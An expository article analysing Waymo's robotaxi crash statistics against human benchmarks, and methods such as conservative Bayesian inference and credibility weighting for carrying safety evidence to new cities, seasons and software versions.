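Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious crashes but does not yet report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Over shorter distances, a record with no fatal crashes is weak evidence of safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 0.022 vehicles in fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 vehicles per 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

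At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet could have no more than one over that distance to be significantly safer than human drivers at the 95% level.

The required distance also depends on the city. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compares fatal crash rates in the 50 most populous American urban areas. On surface streets (all roads except freeways), drivers in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average was about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. If a city's fatality rate were a third of the figure Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would need to drive about 825 million miles without a fatality to show that it matched that rate, rather than 275 million.

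### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a crash rate from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It counts the passenger vehicles in those crashes on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and divides that count by the miles passenger vehicles drove on those roads.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a fleet's own crash rate is a rate per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the 1.9 figure would overstate its risk relative to human drivers by a factor of nearly 1.8.

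Waymo next corrects the human benchmark for crashes that drivers do not report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. A federal order requires Waymo, like all operators, to report every alleged injury. To make the two sides comparable, Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not suit each city. It does not correct the benchmarks for airbag or serious crashes. If people fail to report some of those too, the true reductions are larger than the published ones.

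Finally, Waymo reweights the human crash rate to match where its cars drive, much as engineers can reweight test results to match a new city's weather. It divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. A fleet that drives mostly in areas where people crash more often is therefore compared with a human crash rate above the city's average.

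The San Francisco results show how much this step can matter. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, did not correct for unreported crashes, and found a human rate of about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, or 4.56 without its correction for under-reporting, which is still more than three times as high. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's uncorrected benchmarks are 1.33 and 1.69, very close to the 1.33 and 1.73 that Teoh and colleagues found. San Francisco probably differs because Waymo's cars there drive mostly in the dense city, where people crash more often per mile than across the wider region. If so, the higher benchmark is right for a claim about those streets, but not for a claim about the Bay Area as a whole.

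### Why the reduction differs between cities

The table gives injury crashes in each city, with rates per million miles.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
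| Atlanta | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |
| All | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's rate varies between 0.52 and 0.86, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the variation in the reductions therefore comes from differences in the human rate. Phoenix shows a reduction of 71% against its own benchmark, but would show 85% against the pooled benchmark of 3.77.

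The pooled figure also depends on where the fleet drives. If Waymo split its miles equally between Phoenix and Los Angeles and every rate in the table stayed the same, its average rate would be 0.71 against a human rate of 2.22, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 68%. The pooled figure is therefore a poor prediction for a new city.

### Conditions the comparison does not match

The benchmark does not account for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. In a separate study of four metropolitan areas, Waymo's researchers used hourly traffic data and found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times at weekends. People do only 1.5% of their driving in those hours, while Waymo does about 6%. If driving then is four times as risky as average, adjusting for this difference would raise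 the human benchmark by about 14%, so the main results probably understate Waymo's advantage by ignoring the time of day. With benchmarks matched by place, day and hour, the study found that Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 127 million miles, with 53% of the reduction between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

Neither side of the comparison includes snow, because Waymo's five areas get hardly any. There is also little evidence about rain. Two of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed were on wet roads, but researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for wet roads because nobody publishes mileage by weather for either side.

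The mileage is harder to interpret for freeways. Waymo says it has driven only limited distances on them. Its benchmark excludes freeways, but its explanation of the method does not specify whether the 271.3 million miles also exclude them. If the total includes freeway miles, the comparison overstates Waymo's advantage, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. The effect would probably be small. If 10% of the miles were on freeways and none of the injury crashes were, the rate on surface streets would be 183 / 244 = 0.75 per million miles, and the reduction would be 80%. A claim about freeway safety needs its own count and benchmark. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human crash rates for that purpose, with separate figures for freeways and surface streets.

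Waymo's driverless cars also have human help. In uncommon or difficult situations, a car can send a remote worker a request for information. The record is therefore evidence about the cars and this service together, and a change in the service's staffing could affect how well the old results apply.

### What pooling over software versions hides

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software and hardware. Suppose older versions drove 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and a new version drove 21.3 million with 1.2. The pooled rate would be 0.65, barely above the older versions' rate, although the cars now on the road would be having injury crashes twice as often.

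Waymo replies that researchers often pool versions, and even manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles make up most of its total, and that dividing the data would make each result less certain. In its analysis of 170 million miles, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. A version in service for four weeks would cover about 16 million miles. If it had no serious crashes, that distance would support a claim that its rate is below 3/16 = 0.19 per million miles, just under the human rate of 0.21. Mileage can therefore hardly establish a version's safety before it is replaced. Waymo relies instead on tests before each release and on its safety case.

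Comparing successive updates gives a rough estimate of recent performance. At the end of December 2025, after 170.7 million miles (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026), the reduction in serious crashes was 92%. At the end of March, after more than 220 million miles, it was 94% (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). At a human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, both percentages correspond to about three for the fleet, the same total as in June. The fleet therefore seems to have had none in the roughly 100 million miles it drove in the first half of 2026, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 21. Later updates could change this, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

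Injury crashes were too few in the early years to show a trend. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles. That rate is based on about three crashes and has an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles, so it is compatible with today's rate of 0.67.

### The RAVE checklist and independent comparisons

Researchers from Waymo, the IIHS and elsewhere have agreed on a checklist of good practices for such studies, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). It recommends counting the same kinds of crash for driverless and human-driven cars, accounting for differences in reporting, and matching places, road types and operating conditions as far as the data allow. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the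 crash rate if the starting figure is 250,000, but lowers it by only 25% if the starting figure is 750,000. Waymo has assessed its own method against the checklist. Following the checklist reveals which data are missing, such as human mileage in the rain, but cannot supply them.

Teoh and colleagues handled reporting differences another way. They reduced 1,692 federal crash records to 977 separate incidents and read the description of each. After excluding those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or happened under manual driving, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which counts against the automated cars. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own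 figure of 82%, although the two methods differ a good deal.

The agreement is weaker in the details. For all reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. The San Francisco result uses the broad regional benchmark and is based on 25 crashes, so its interval is wide, from about 4% to 58%. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but this is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. They also counted three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected for human drivers, but the interval is too wide to show which rate is higher. Waymo's longer record has nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

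Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human-driven cars. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims leave out many crashes for which the other driver was responsible, so these figures don't measure the difference in total crashes.

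*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a method that needs no mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in federal reports from all operators with the mix in a national sample of human crashes. A language model sorted the crashes by type from their written descriptions. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for automated cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, whereas the ratio for human drivers is 1. The model identified the crash type correctly about 74% of the time overall, and checks on the single-vehicle result suggest that its errors made that difference look smaller than it is.

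The findings fit Waymo's breakdown by crash type. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The mix of crash types can't show how often cars crash, since one type's share can fall simply because others became more common, but it does indicate where the improvement lies. Waymo's cars avoid nearly all of the intersection crashes but only about half of the front-to-rear ones, most of which probably start with the driver behind.

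None of these results applies to driverless cars in general. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless car operators in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while Cruise had a much higher one. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

### Objections and replies

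One objection is that the evidence is not independent of the operators. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that crash reports collected for regulators are not enough on their own to compare safety, because they omit mileage and fleets drive in different conditions. Often only the operator has the missing information, and it has an interest in the result. Waymo points out that the crash reports are public and that anyone can download its data and repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using their own method, but their mileage data came from Waymo. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can check most of the calculation but not the distance driven.

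Critics also say the average human driver is too low a standard. A Streetsblog USA headline (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that it is measuring how its service affects present-day traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The insurance comparison with newer cars partly answers the objection, because the reductions were nearly as large, but newer cars can have drunk drivers too. A regulator that wanted robotaxis to match a careful driver would need evidence that crash statistics do not yet provide.

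Robotaxis often drive empty, so their crashes put fewer people at risk. About half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above a minimum severity injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that its counts include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82%, the same as for injuries, which is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the result. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, although Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it.

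The statistics also leave out harm that involves no collision with the robotaxi. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match police data on human drivers, which do not list such vehicles either. If a robotaxi brakes oddly and another driver swerves into a third car, the crash does not count against the robotaxi. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Waymo responds to concerns about stopped cars by saying that its figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits one. Those figures do not include delays to emergency services, so a city that cares about ambulance access has to record them separately.

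## Carrying driving evidence to a new city, season or software version

Waymo's crash record comes from five areas with hardly any snow and from software that the company keeps replacing. When Waymo opens in another city or installs a new version, an assessor has to decide how much of that record still counts. The assessor could reuse all of it or discard it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, is close to the second option because it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability and the old record remains relevant, though less so than before. Safety engineers and insurers have each developed a method for deciding how much weight old evidence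 should keep.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior. The assessor then multiplies each one by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the observed results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The result depends on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to defend only a few statements about the prior. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those statements and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

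Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a car that has driven through the winter in one city and now faces the summer. The car and the roads are the same, but the mix of weather, light and traffic is different. Let A be the probability that the car fails in a random winter scenario (a short sequence of traffic events), and B the same probability in summer. The claim is that B is at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor makes three statements before testing:

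- P(A ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8
- P(B ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8
- P(B ≤ A) = 0.9

The third statement, the "no worse than before" assumption, makes winter evidence relevant to summer. It is supported by the smaller share of adverse scenarios in summer, which is 9% compared with 14% in winter in an invented example. If the car completes m winter and n summer scenarios without failing, the prior probability of each pair of values (A, B) is multiplied by (1 − A)^m × (1 − B)^n.

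With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and none from winter, the reported worst-case confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899. Those 1,000 winter scenarios are estimated to replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of each further winter scenario soon shrinks.

Salako and colleagues had already derived the worst-case prior for constraints of this kind. The table shows this prior for the winter example. The last column gives each row's prior probability multiplied by the chance of completing 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

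| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | After testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.621 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The claim is true in the first and last rows, so the confidence is 0.621 / (0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030) = 0.847. Winter driving is evidence against the third row, where the car is too dangerous in both seasons, but not against the second, where it is perfect in winter and slightly too dangerous in summer. Once the third row's value is small, more winter evidence can rule out little more.

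This prior satisfies all three statements, so the published figure of 0.899 cannot be the lowest confidence consistent with them. Either the calculation used a further restriction or it contains an error. The estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace 120 summer ones is better supported, since the formula of Salako and colleagues gives a fairly close figure of about 160.

With 200 summer scenarios, the same formula gives a confidence that peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 winter scenarios and then falls. After 10,000 it is 0.755, lower than the 0.827 the assessor would have had by ignoring winter. This happens because a very long clean winter record makes it more likely that the car is perfect in winter, and the worst-case prior pairs perfection in winter with inadequacy in summer. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this belief unreasonable, but nothing the assessor has stated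 rules it out. Salako and colleagues advise treating an absurd worst case as a possible sign that the assessor has left out relevant knowledge. The assessor may then add a constraint, but only if evidence supports it, and not because it gives a better answer.

### When "no worse than before" is wrong

A smaller share of adverse scenarios does not guarantee a lower failure rate. The guarantee that Salako and colleagues describe requires that each type of situation be as difficult as before and that the more difficult types have become rarer. Suppose the car fails five times as often in adverse scenarios as in ordinary ones. If its failure rate in ordinary scenarios is 1 unit, its overall rate is 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 5 = 1.56 in winter and 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 5 = 1.36 in summer. But if more cyclists in summer raise the failure rate in ordinary scenarios by 22%, the overall rate is the same in summer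 as in winter.

Even a little doubt that a new system is at least as reliable as the old one can account for most of its expected failure probability. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider an old system with a known failure probability p and an assessor who has confidence c that its replacement is no worse. Before any testing, the replacement's expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − p)c. If p is 0.001 and c is 99%, this upper limit is about 0.011, eleven times the old system's failure probability, because the remaining 1% allows for a system that always fails.

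A short test would reveal a system that always fails but could easily miss a smaller deterioration. If the car's true failure rate in summer were 0.002, twice the limit, it would have a 67% chance of completing 200 summer scenarios without a failure.

Weak confidence in the assumption can make the old evidence worthless. In another example, Salako and colleagues consider a company that wants 95% confidence that its car causes at most one fatality per 100 million miles in a new city. The company is already 90% confident that the true rate is a hundred times lower than that. If it used no evidence from elsewhere, it would need 75.5 million fatality-free miles in the new city. Their formulas give these requirements when it does use evidence from an old city:

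| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Fatality-free miles in the old city | Miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.5 million | about 51 million |
| 95% | 460 million | about 17 million |
| 80% | 75.5 million | about 88 million |

At 80%, the old miles do not reduce the requirement. At 95%, they reduce it most when there are about 460 million of them. Beyond that, the requirement rises again for the same reason as in the winter example.

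The method also applies to a new software version in the same city. Littlewood and colleagues show that using what is known about the old version as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version really is no worse. Suppose the old version fails either once in 1,000 demands or once in 10, with equal probability. If an assessor uses this as the prior for the new version, 100 tests without a failure practically rule out the higher rate, and the expected failure rate is 0.001. But the update may only have reduced the higher rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The new version would then be at least as good as the old one in either case, yet a version that fails once in 100 demands could quite easily pass all 100 tests. The expected failure rate after testing would be 0.0036, more than three times the assessor's figure.

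*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also warns that no single prior is the most cautious for every question. A prior that gives the highest expected failure rate can still give an optimistic level of confidence that the rate is below a given limit.

Poor records can also make driving evidence misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether to stop a car's planned manoeuvre. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that if the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Ideally, the log would also give the software version and driving conditions for each decision, so that a later assessor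 could select the records that resemble the new use.

### Credibility weighting

Insurers have long had to set prices for customers with short records. Their solution, credibility weighting, combines a customer's own record with the average for the whole group. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Doyeon Jang treats cities as the customers. The estimated crash rate for a city is

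Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate), where Z = w / (w + K).

Here w is the number of miles driven in the city. K is the typical variance of a city's results from one period to the next, divided by the variance between cities. If results within a city fluctuate a lot, K is large and the city's own record gets less weight. The average gets less weight when cities truly differ a lot, because K is then small.

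The data cover 648 Waymo crashes in federal reports from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The average is 5.59 crashes per million miles. The rates are much higher than Waymo's injury crash rates because they include minor crashes.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Weight Z | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
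| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, which is how far a fleet would have to drive in a city before that city's own record counted for half of its estimate. Austin had the highest crash rate, but its combined rate is close to the average because the fleet drove so few miles there.

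The differences between cities may be smaller than the table suggests. Jang had no mileage by city for these months, so he divided the total according to each city's share of all Waymo miles through December 2025, which was 40% for Phoenix and 6% for Austin. Comparing Waymo's cumulative mileage through December with its totals through March 2026 implies that Phoenix had only about 27% of the miles in the first quarter of 2026, and Austin 11%. If those shares applied to the whole period, the rates would be 4.3 in Phoenix (the lowest), 5.6 in Austin and 7.2 in San Francisco (the highest).

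Jang tested how well each model transfers by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. A single pooled rate predicted badly. The three cities other than Phoenix averaged 7.4 crashes per million miles, which predicts about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but there were 134. Jang scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual counts, so scores closer to zero are better. The pooled rate scored −133 over the four cities, while four models that allowed cities to differ scored between −28 and −30. Much of their advantage comes from predicting a wide range of possible counts instead of a single rate with only random variation around it.

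### Learned similarity and the missing version effect

One of the four models also learns which cities resemble each other. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 small areas and described each by its roads, population, land use and past fatal crashes. A neural network learned to place areas with similar human crash rates close together. The model then gives more weight to evidence from similar cities. San Francisco, for example, has a similarity of 0.87 to Boston and 0.80 to Miami on a scale where 1 means identical.

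So far, there is no evidence that learning the similarity between cities improves the predictions. The model that treats cities as interchangeable scored −28.2, and the one with learned similarity scored −30.2. Jang attributes this result to having only four cities, and estimates by simulation that with about twelve, a single test would have an 80% chance of favouring learned similarity over a simpler measure of distance between cities. The simulation assumes that the learned similarities are correct, so it estimates how many cities would be needed to detect a benefit if there is one. Waymo operates in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, but its safety analysis covers only five areas.

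The model also predicts crash rates for three cities that were not in its crash data:

| City | Median crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.045–11.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |

The upper end of Miami's interval is about 250 times the lower end, so an insurer could hardly use it to set a price. The medians are also suspiciously low. All three are less than half of Phoenix's 2.90, the lowest observed rate, even though the model is supposed to draw on data from the observed cities.

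The reason appears to be that the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For known cities, the model calculates the logarithm of the crash rate by adding a baseline, effects for roads, weather, city and software version, and an interaction between city and version. For the version that accounts for about 99% of the crashes, the omitted effect is 1.81, which multiplies the crash rate by e^1.81, or about 6. Restoring it raises the medians to about 4.2 for Miami, 6.0 for Denver and 7.2 for Boston, all within the observed range. The intervals would also move up, and Miami's would be roughly 0.3 to 69.

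Waymo does not publish mileage by version, so the estimated effect may largely reflect how the model divided the miles. It does not mean that this version is six times as dangerous as a typical one. An insurer who used the published medians would still set prices far too low and misread early results. Three crashes in the first million miles in Miami would look like a very bad start, although Phoenix has almost exactly that rate.

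### Measuring the similarity of driving conditions

Both methods depend on a judgement about how similar the old and new conditions are. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divide driving into categories such as "rain, urban, night, heavy traffic, low speed" and compare how common each category is in the tests and in use. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

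D = ½ Σ |p − q|,

where p and q are a category's shares in the two settings. It is 0 if the shares are all the same and 1 if the settings have no category in common. For a city with 2% rainy miles and one with 15%, D = ½ × (0.13 + 0.13) = 0.13.

They also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two. It is about 0.03 for the two cities. Unlike some related measures, it stays finite when a category is missing from one setting.

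The true shares in use are unknown, so the analyst must estimate them from limited observations. The analyst starts with an expected share for each category and counts that expectation as 5 to 20 observations. If the analyst expects a category to make up 10% of driving but observes it 3 times in 100, the estimated share is (0.5 + 3) / 105 = 3.3% when the expectation counts as 5 observations, and (2 + 3) / 120 = 4.2% when it counts as 20. Repeating this for every category gives a range for D, and a wide range suggests that the analyst needs more data.

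Their numerical example is less convincing than the method. It uses 32 categories and 1,600 test scenarios, which deliberately over-represent difficult conditions. They report a distance of only 0.001 to 0.005 and conclude that the tests are highly representative. But they give counts only for the test scenarios, and the reported distance shrinks towards zero as the analyst's expectations get less weight. This would happen if they had compared the tests with themselves. Comparing the tests directly with the expected shares gives a distance of about 0.11.

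Even an accurate distance does not measure risk. A change in the mix of driving conditions can alter the average failure rate by at most D times the difference between the car's highest and lowest failure rates across those conditions. That limit is useful only if the difference is small. Suppose 0.5% of driving moves into a condition in which the car fails 1,000 times as often as usual. D is 0.005, but the overall failure rate becomes about six times as high. D also does not reflect changes within a category, such as rain that now hides the road markings.

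### Atlanta as a test of transfer

Waymo's cars have driven in Atlanta since 2025 (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*). In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published its first safety results for the city, covering 5.4 million miles to the end of March. Its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Both differences were statistically significant. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 over that distance.

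The data through June 2026 can test whether the older record would have predicted this. In the other four areas, Waymo had 176 injury crashes in 262.7 million miles, or 0.67 per million. At that rate, Atlanta's 8.6 million miles would have produced about six injury crashes, and there were seven. The pooled rate therefore predicted Atlanta's injury crashes well, although pooling failed badly for all reported crashes in Phoenix. One reason may be that Waymo's injury crash rate varies less between cities than its rate of all reported crashes. With only seven crashes, however, the true rate in Atlanta could be anywhere from half to two and a half times the rate elsewhere.

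Waymo's results in Atlanta are good evidence that its safety doesn't depend on something peculiar to its first four areas. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute whom Waymo quotes, said that the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. If only half of all cities would show a large reduction, the chance of finding one in all five would be about 3%.

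That calculation treats the cities as a random sample, but Waymo chose them and carried out a safety review before deploying its cars. Success in Atlanta is therefore evidence about cities that Waymo selects and prepares for, not about cities in general. It is also evidence about recent software, since Waymo drove none of its Atlanta miles with the versions it used early on in Phoenix.

A single failure would need the same caution. In *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, Lewinsky presented Austin as the exception in the IIHS study. That result rested on only two crashes, so it was compatible with a crash rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's longer record in Austin shows a large reduction.

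A stricter test would be to publish a predicted crash rate, with an interval, before a service opens. Jang left Atlanta out of the credibility model, so Atlanta's crashes and mileage could still be used to test the corrected formula. A good result there would support using the model for similar cities, but not for driving in snow in Denver or Boston.

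## Road conditions that testing did not cover

Waymo's engineers know that the company's record includes hardly any snow, so they can plan winter tests before relying on the cars in a cold city, but they can't do the same for conditions nobody has thought of. Even an anticipated condition can cause harm if the cars have encountered it too rarely or if a software update changes how they respond to it. Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 include examples of both.

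### Known and unknown hazards

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022 to deal with "safety of the intended functionality". This means avoiding harm that occurs even when nothing has broken, either because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. For example, the software of a working camera might mistake a reflection for open road. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a camera going dead.

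ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car meets a red light and stops. | The car often misses cones in low sun, and its engineers know this. |
| Unknown | The car meets an escaped horse for the first time and stops. | The car would take a gap between two cones for a lane, but nobody has tried it. |

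Engineers first look for hazardous scenarios that could arise when weaknesses in the system combine with triggering conditions, such as glare or an odd road layout. They then improve the system or restrict its use until these scenarios are no longer hazardous, and run tests to confirm it. To find what their analysis missed, they drive in varied traffic, search recorded driving and run randomised simulations. They aim to reduce the remaining risk to a level the developer has justified in advance, since nobody can reduce it to zero.

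The sorting applies to one version of the system in one set of conditions. A new type of scooter on the streets adds unknown scenarios. A software update can introduce a hazard into a scenario that engineers had tested and found safe.

### How many rare conditions a test misses

If a condition occurs r times per mile on average, the chance that a test of n miles never meets it is about e^(−rn), the same formula as for a clean crash record. Adding up this chance over all conditions gives the number that the test should miss. Suppose a city has 1,110 distinct rare conditions, and most of them are very rare:

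| Each condition occurs once per | Number of conditions | Missed in 10 million miles | Missed in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million miles | 100 | 37 | 0 |
| 100 million miles | 1,000 | 905 | 368 |
| All | 1,110 | 942 | 368 |

A test of 10 million miles misses 85% of the conditions. Each missed condition is very unlikely on any given trip, but together they occur 12.7 times per million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would therefore encounter them about 50 times in its first week. A test of 100 million miles would still miss a third of all the conditions.

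Nobody knows how many rare conditions there are, so a developer can't show that a list of them is complete. But a developer can estimate how often new ones will turn up, using a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The formula divides the number of conditions that occurred exactly once in the test by the distance driven. In the example, about 127 conditions would occur exactly once in the shorter test of 10 million miles, which gives the correct rate of 12.7 per million miles. The formula works because when many conditions occur only once in a test, many others like them probably didn't occur at all.

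The estimate depends on someone recognising which encounters are distinct, and on the mix of conditions staying the same. It does not show which new conditions will be dangerous. A single encounter with a condition is also weak evidence that the car can handle it, because a car that fails in one encounter out of five has an 80% chance of getting through the only one in the test.

### Scenario catalogues and simulation

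Developers can list rare conditions and create them deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. A scenario catalogue often describes each situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the car approaches a closed freeway ramp at night". A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, such as an approach speed of 30 to 65 miles per hour and 5 to 20 metres between cones. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so a tester can run it. Five quantities with ten values each give 100,000 concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, they amount to about 830 hours of simulated driving, which a large group of computers could finish overnight.

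Developers fill catalogues of test situations from crash databases, recorded traffic, traffic law and expert suggestions. Crash databases mostly contain human drivers' mistakes, and an automated car may make different ones. Testing against a catalogue also shows only how the car handles the situations in it, and developers have to decide which quantities to vary and how far.

Simulation lets engineers create dangerous situations cheaply without putting anyone at risk. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, consider this a significant advantage but warn that the gap between simulation and reality creates its own risk. They recommend returning to real roads gradually while improving both the simulator and the driving system.

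A simulated result can count as evidence about real roads only if the developer shows that the simulator reproduces whatever could make the car fail. A simulator that gives the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects can't reveal a failure to recognise a cone, so the simulated sensors need the same errors as the real ones. Other road users have to react to the car as real people would. Engineers sometimes replay recorded traffic instead of inventing its behaviour, but if the new software brakes where the old software did not, the recorded driver behind does not react. The software tested in simulation also has to be the version that will drive on the road, with the same processing delays.

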